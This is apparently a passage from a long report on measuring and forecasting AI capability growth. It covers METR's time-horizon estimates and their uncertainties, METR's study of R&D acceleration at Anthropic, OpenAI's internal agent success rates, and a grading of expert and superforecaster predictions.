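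Whatever the exact figure, the pace after 2023 was faster than before. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January results, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed this partly to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Developers could raise spending on reinforcement learning very quickly because it started as a small part of their computing budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part. The prediction is based on the cause of the growth, so it could prove right even though the trend line shows no sign of slowing.

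### When the tests run out of hard tasks

Three weeks after it began using the new tasks, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart. The model's estimated horizon, corrected in March, was 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 15 months.

The interval is so wide because the test is saturated, meaning it is so easy that it can't distinguish between stronger systems. METR (2026) explained in March that the set contained no task longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the long tasks, few results show where its success rate drops to half, so the estimate relies more on the assumed shape of the curve.

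Better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person under 15 minutes. When the researchers replaced those failures with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) had warned that the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because they all come from one curve with two adjustable numbers.

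A handful of tasks affected the estimate as much as the curve did. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the model's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them, and METR's researchers thought the scores looked legitimate.

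The human times are also noisy. The researchers estimate that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four. These errors inflate the longest horizons, because some tasks that look like 20-hour tasks are really shorter, and a model that passes them gets credit for 20 hours. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by 30%, but the researchers could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

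In April, the journalist Timothy Lee suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to it and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. So the slowdown that some expected had not arrived by late 2026.

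The longer tasks reduce the saturation but make the comparison with humans less reliable, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Measuring those times would mean paying several skilled engineers for a week or more per task, and some would fail the task.

The researchers also added a few tasks that require judgement and that no program can mark. In one, models had to design a test of AI systems that METR could use in its own work, and staff scored the designs. A year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", though the staff thought none of the designs were good enough to use. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend to them.

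### How far the errors move a forecast

Nguyen and Fithian asked whether a doubling means the same thing at every point on the scale. Using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, they estimated how hard each task was for the systems, without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty does rise this way over most of the range, but it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a system that can do three-minute tasks is already close to doing half-hour ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted held-out results better than the best of METR's own variants.

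The easy stretch may have made growth in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was, but it can't explain why the faster trend continued in 2025. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour, so the leading models crossed the easy stretch between those two releases. Growth then continued at much the same speed, with the horizon doubling every three to four months over the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, depending on whether the public tasks are counted. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential.

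In another re-analysis, the post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, but the horizons changed much more. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR's method uses only the times of people who succeeded, and counting failed attempts as well raises the horizons by 28–47%.

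The two results are compatible because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down and leaves its slope alone. The effect on a forecast date is fixed, however far ahead the date is. With a doubling time of four months, the corrections come to this:

| Change in the analysis | Change in the 50% horizon | Change in the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% longer | 1–2 months earlier |
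| All human times too short or too long by a factor of 2.3 | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 5 months earlier or later |
| Other reasonable curves, recent models | up to 35% shorter | up to 2½ months later |
| Private tasks only, Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% shorter | 3 months later |

The last two rows assume that the forecaster extends the trend from the latest model. The measured slope would be too low if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

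The choice of period affects the forecast more than any row in the table. Five more doublings would lengthen a 12-hour horizon to 384 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. That would take about 32 months at the pace measured since 2019, 22 months at the pace since 2023, and 15 months at the pace since 2024. All three figures come from the same chart, and the gap between the longest and the shortest grows with each further doubling.

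The growth in time horizons on this kind of task between 2023 and 2026 is therefore the best-supported part of the record. It appears in every re-analysis, and reasonable estimates of the doubling time range from roughly three to five and a half months. Claims that a particular model can do a 12-hour task are much less well supported, and the figures for the newest models, which forecasters most want to use, are the least reliable.

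The data also don't determine how the trend will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four differently shaped curves fit the version 1.1 results equally well, match over the past and diverge widely afterwards. METR uses a straight line on the logarithmic plot because it has seen no sign of slowing, but the early part of an S-curve would look straight too.

The re-analyses also share a weakness, because they all use METR's tasks, timings and marking. Costa found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit came from METR, so an unnoticed flaw in how METR chose its tasks would affect all 52. Records from inside the AI companies could provide an independent check, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative.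 Publications from OpenAI and Google suggest far shorter horizons on everyday work. Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, estimates derived from the ECI are 33 to 41 times as long as the companies' own.

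## Evidence from inside AI companies on the pace of progress

Outsiders can test an AI model only once its developer gives them access. By then the developer's staff may have used it for months, and they know how often it fails at their own work. Some of this inside knowledge about Anthropic and OpenAI became public in November 2026. METR researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI reported that its agents, models that carry out multi-step work on a computer, still failed at most research tasks that would take a person a few hours.

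### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores, training compute, headcount and staff surveys. Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic never released. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR could place these models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date most employees gained access. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

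The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the index that combines many tests into one score. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

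The main estimate is that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as would have taken nearly two at the old pace. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as how to model the difficulty of the tests. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace is the better guide, and its low end is hardly a speed-up.

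The 1.4 figure also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's scores rose fairly slowly before late 2025, so a return to the industry's normal pace would look like acceleration. METR suggested that the earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change of slope look more likely than a single jump.

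Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. They relied partly on evidence that nobody else can check, because Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic redacted this material because it could help other developers speed up.

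METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and kept control of its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. But it acknowledged that it needs the companies' goodwill for future access. Even publishing all the redacted evidence might not settle the question, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

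Outsiders can miss details of how much AI is speeding up research inside companies. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same report Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

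### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, then without AI Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas.

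In informal Slack polls, the company's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and had cited its own research on how badly people judge such speedups. Also, a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for chips to run it.

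AI's effect on individual workers is difficult to measure even in an experiment. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 20% slower in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a second experiment with newer tools gave unreliable results, because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The people who gained most from the tools were probably the most likely to stay away, so the experiment would have understated the benefit.

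### Why AI research by AI could change the slope

AI progress has so far depended on companies adding researchers and chips. If better models can do some of the research, improvements in the models will help produce further improvements.

Whether this makes the trend steeper depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each step of progress, equal to a year's progress at the old pace, needs 1.3 times as much research effort as the last, while the improved models multiply the available effort by 1.6 with the same staff and chips. Each step then takes 1.3 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.81, of the time the last one took. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about ten, eight and six and a half. If better models multiply the effort by only 1.2, each step takes 8% longer than the last unless the company keeps adding staff and chips. A forecaster extending the old trend would underestimate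 progress in the first case and, if the company stopped adding staff and chips, overestimate it in the second.

A single improvement in tools might double the pace only once, and the trend would then continue as a steeper straight line. METR's estimate of 1.9 is consistent with either this or the start of a self-reinforcing process.

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought tries to work out which is more likely by splitting the process into three links. Better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings strengthen the first link most, because the supply of research labour grew much faster than he would have expected from two years' worth of progress.

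The second link could fail if researchers need more chips to test all their new ideas. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But a shortage of compute could still cap the pace at several times today's. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the evidence is still inconclusive on whether there will be an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating until AI far surpasses people.

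Trends in AI have also sped up for other reasons. Epoch AI attributes the faster progress since 2024 to reasoning models. In 2026, OpenAI made a sudden gain in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. METR published an analysis of the gain on 24 November. In reply, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, wrote in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that had gone unused. On this account, the backlog caused the jump, and the pace should fall again once the backlog is gone. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that other explanations need to improve on it.

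### OpenAI's record of delegated work

Test scores show little about how well agents do the jobs researchers give them. OpenAI has published more on this than Anthropic. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI cautions that its supply of chips had also grown. High-level planning was a tiny share of the agents' work.

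OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests and how long each task would have taken a person, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), published on 18 November, extends these measurements to October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from fitting METR's success curve to those rates, with each group of tasks placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its range.

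| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours finished without intervention | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours finished without intervention | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. That is not much slower than the 3.6 months METR measured on its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved because the agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. This is a rough calculation from two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures are less reliable because they lie well below two hours.

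OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a workload consisted only of these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from a fifth of it to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% with the same agents. A shift of this kind may have happened, because OpenAI's September data showed a notable increase in monitoring work between January and August.

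The change could also hide progress, if researchers trusted the agents with harder tasks of the same length. Without a fixed set of tasks, nobody can tell which effect was larger. Researchers do find the agents useful, since the heaviest users were running up bills of up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI nonetheless says that people are still central to its research (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

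### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that company data like these undermine the best-known AI forecasts. He converted the ECI scores of the models that OpenAI and Google measured into time horizons on METR's scale, then compared these with the models' performance inside the two companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam also estimated the horizon of the most capable models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon would therefore be about 12 minutes, close to the 16 minutes in the table.

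He blames benchmark design. Researchers need tasks that a program can mark, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

One of the three objections Naam discusses is that the ECI may be the wrong measure, since the horizons converted from it are not direct measurements and the conversion could overestimate them for the strongest models. But a large gap remains without the ECI. In METR's own November results, leading models had horizons of about a working week at 50% success, roughly 18 times the 2¼ hours calculated from OpenAI's data, though the two figures may not describe the same models.

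Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. METR's findings suggest unusually fast progress at Anthropic. To make up a 33-fold gap, however, Anthropic would need a lead of five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest pace. Its best public model has no such lead over OpenAI's on the ECI. Anthropic may still use its models internally more effectively than OpenAI does, but it has not published comparable data, and Naam urges it to do so.

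The third objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible, at least as requested. People had finished most of the tasks in METR's earlier set, so a model could in principle pass nearly all of them. Impossible tasks lower an 80% horizon especially sharply. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Excluding the impossible tasks from the October figures would double the 80% horizon, from about 16 minutes to a little over half an hour, but the converted benchmark horizon would still be about 12 times as long.

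Naam's gap is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. It is also compatible with much of what METR found at Anthropic, because METR estimated how fast models were improving on well-specified tasks, while Naam estimated how well they do on messy ones. METR also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Its November tests found a similar weakness in judgement, with models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

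Agents can also speed up research while failing often. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take three hours, and agents finish 46% of them. If handing over and checking each task takes half an hour, the researcher spends five hours on that and about 16 hours on the tasks the agents failed. The work takes about 21 hours instead of 30, a speedup of about 1.4 times, even though the agents are far less than 80% reliable at such tasks.

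The two readings imply different dates for when AI will be able to do research without people. If benchmark horizons stay 33 times too long, forecasters should add about 18 months to every date for real work that they read off the benchmark trend. If the gap keeps widening, the delay will grow. OpenAI's data support a widening gap much more strongly at 80% success than at 50%, where performance on real work has improved nearly as fast as on METR's tests. An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful to a researcher who checks the results, but a company that wants agents to run long projects unattended needs far higher reliability, because an unnoticed early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

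## AI forecasts compared with what happened

Many AI forecasters have attached numbers and dates to their forecasts, which can therefore be graded as the Army's scientists graded forecasts of the 2020 battlefield. Most of the AI forecasts that have come due looked ahead three years or less, while the military ones looked ahead 20 to 30. But the AI forecasts answer clearer questions, and many include probabilities.

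### Expert panels and surveys

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to the institute's paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included specialists in those threats and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

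The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that the participants underestimated AI. On three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, superforecasters had on average given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved, and specialists had given 24.6%. The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

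The same people overestimated climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so general caution about new technology can't explain why they underestimated AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Questions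 about AI benchmarks don't concern rare events or slowly changing quantities.

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over one year. A survey by the AI Digest website, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025), drew 421 respondents. Most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and for a test of machine-learning engineering. They overestimated progress on a test of fixing software bugs and underestimated it on tests of computer use and hacking.

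The survey's respondents did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an out-of-date starting figure for OpenAI. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold.

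The institute's newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asks experts new questions every month. In its first rounds in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Researchers at large were further off: in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for such a result was about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

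In a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record when the round opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the round was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

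A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate from March 2025. METR had since estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released from 2023 on. If 80% horizons also grew at that pace, they would reach nearly six hours by the end of the year, close to the six hours forecast by Todd, who sits on the panel.

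### Greenblatt and Cotra

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible because companies were spending far more on reinforcement learning. Such progress could have produced a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that GPT-5, released that month, fell short, with a horizon of a little over two hours.

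In a post, Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Greenblatt suggested that most of the speedup might have been a one-time jump from OpenAI's o3 model, with growth since then closer to the old average. Greenblatt concluded that AI able to match people across the board before 2029 had become substantially less likely. But growth did not fall back to the old average, and a model with a horizon of about 12 hours arrived in February 2026. The fast forecast for August was wrong, but only by about six months.

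Ajeya Cotra made the opposite mistake, underestimating progress. On 14 January 2026, when the record was just under five hours, she forecast that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), dated 5 March, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours. She now guessed more than 100 hours for December.

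METR's November results put the leading models' time horizon at about 40 hours. The January forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.7, while the March forecast now looks too high by a factor of 2.5 or more. Neither figure is final, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and the year has a few weeks left. Still, the March correction may prove less accurate than the January forecast it replaced. American estimators seem to have made a similar mistake when they cut their forecasts of Soviet missiles after the missile gap.

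Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks. She gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and a 20% chance for each of the other five. She scored the forecasts that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence. By then, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game, earned perfect marks at the Mathematical Olympiad and settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, though critics doubted that the systems could write the papers unaided. They were still far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

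Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. That figure is uncertain because she left much of the scoring to two AI models and had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Other forecasters model how AI research works and use the model to estimate dates. The best-known group is the AI Futures Project. In its founding scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI speeds up AI research until it overtakes people. Superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, follows by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 was their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

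In December 2025 the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown on their published graph, but that graph contained an error, and against the corrected curve the pace was 104%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. By the project's own estimate, AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted, and the scenario depends on that speed-up.

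In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland again moved their forecasts of when a leading company would rather lay off its programmers than give up AI to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the changes mainly to METR's faster trend. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon such an AI would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

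In August the group switched to measuring how many times faster AI makes a programmer. The simple version of the method assumes that this speedup minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation at about May 2028.

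Methods based on time horizons and on company revenue gave nearly the same answer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that this agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But all three methods relied on his guesses, so they could share an error, as could experts on a panel who have all watched the same trend.

Less than three months later METR published its assessment of Anthropic. With METR's main estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, and its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the gain, AI's contribution comes to

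1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

The chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was below 4% under the August model, even with Kokotajlo's settings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that research was now five months ahead of the 2025 scenario on this measure. In February, it had been further behind on this measure than on any other. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

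They tried to explain the error by testing different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They did infer that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must recently have been adding more to research speed than the point before it. This fits Brendan Halstead's warning in the August update that the model's input data dated from the previous December and did not properly allow for a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements, which might push 2026 above the trend.

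One of their new estimates keeps only the runs of the old model that reach 1.7 by November, and gives a median of February 2027. Those runs are extreme outcomes of a model that had just failed, so their dates deserve little weight. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The error would be much smaller if the overall speed-up was only 1.3, which METR also thought possible, because AI's share would then be about 1.24. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of reaching the 2027 milestone somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting, partly to make up for having ignored earlier evidence.

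### Whether the errors lean one way

| Forecast | When made | What happened | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (superforecasters) | 2022 | gold standard in July 2025 | too slow |
| 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 (survey) | winter 2024–25 | 40.7% | right |
| 88% on the bug-fixing test by the end of 2025 (survey) | winter 2024–25 | 80.9% | too fast |
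| $16 billion revenue by the end of 2025 (survey) | winter 2024–25 | $30.4 billion | too slow |
| *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions for 2025 | April 2025 | about 65% of the predicted pace | too fast |
| 8-hour horizon by August 2025 (Greenblatt's fast case) | by mid-2025 | a little over 2 hours | too fast |
| 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | about 40 hours in November | too slow |
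| 3.4-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 (expert panel) | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | probably too slow |
| Under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 (AI Futures Project) | August 2026 | 1.7, inferred from METR's report | too slow |

The forecasts for 2025 missed in both directions, some too fast and some too slow, while all three for 2026 were too slow. Todd graded a wider set in October and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public also tended to expect progress too slowly. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* quotes Anthropic's official forecast of March 2025, that AI with the abilities of Nobel prize winners in most fields would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast can soon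 be checked.

The lean towards forecasting slow progress is weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests, because most of the misses share one cause, the faster pace since 2024. Similarly, one misjudgement of Soviet intentions lay behind dozens of low missile forecasts in the 1960s. Grading forecasts early also exaggerates the lean. A forecast of 24 hours by December can be proved too low as soon as a model passes 24 hours, but a forecast of 200 hours can't be proved too high until the year is over.

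Earlier records show no consistent bias towards predicting AI progress too fast or too slow. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 settled questions from a forecasting website and found no evidence of bias in either direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted dates for 32 milestones six years earlier, and found their timing about right overall. Forecasters have also been right, so far, that AI would have little effect on total output and employment. A planner who moved every AI date forward because of the misses of 2026 could repeat the estimators' mistake of the 1960s.

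### Extrapolation against judgement

Extrapolating the trend since 2024 would have come closer than Cotra's forecast of 24 hours to the 40 hours METR measured. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending that for a year at the pace on METR's older set of tasks gives about 17 hours using the trend since 2019, 22 using the trend since 2023, and 49 using the trend since 2024. Cotra's forecast was closer than the first two.

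Forecasters' judgement therefore went wrong mainly in choosing which trend line to extend. Todd admits to often picking a figure in 2025 that was halfway between the old pace and the new one, because it was unclear whether the new pace would last. That was a reasonable hedge, and Greenblatt had evidence for a slowdown in August. A forecaster who always extended the newest and steepest line would have done best in this period, but would do badly after a temporary jump.

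Extrapolation also did well at predicting the progress of AI forecasting. Alexander (2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) recalls that people who extend trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. By July 2026 AI had probably drawn level with them on one benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

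These grades don't settle the disagreement about the longer term. In spring 2026 the institute's expert panel gave an 80% chance that AI would be able to do most non-physical work better than nearly all professionals before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if that happened. The AI Futures Project now gives a 35–65% chance that AI at least as capable will exist before 2028. Comparing the two groups' short-term records may not help decide between them, because in the 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views of the risks up to 2100.

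## Whether AI forecasting shares the conditions that broke defence forecasts

Short-term records can't show when AI will overtake professionals, so we should consider whether AI trends are the kind that break. Six conditions recur in the defence forecasts that failed. AI forecasting clearly shares four and partly shares the other two.

| Condition | Defence case | AI counterpart | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
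| The proxy measure drifts from what matters | Soviet missile tests stopped indicating deployment | Benchmarks suggest far longer time horizons than companies see in their own work | Yes |
| The driver runs out or starts feeding on itself | Heat and budgets stopped the rise in aircraft speed | Chip supply grows more slowly than training runs, while AI speeds up AI research | Yes |
| Someone decides the trend and may react to the forecast | Soviet planners held warheads at a plateau | Companies and governments discuss slowing down | Partly |
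| Parties with a stake hold the evidence | The Air Force gave the highest missile figures | AI companies control the data on their unreleased models | Yes |
| The record is short or thin at the leading edge | Analysts in 1959 had no launchers to count | Few tests are long enough for the newest models | Yes |
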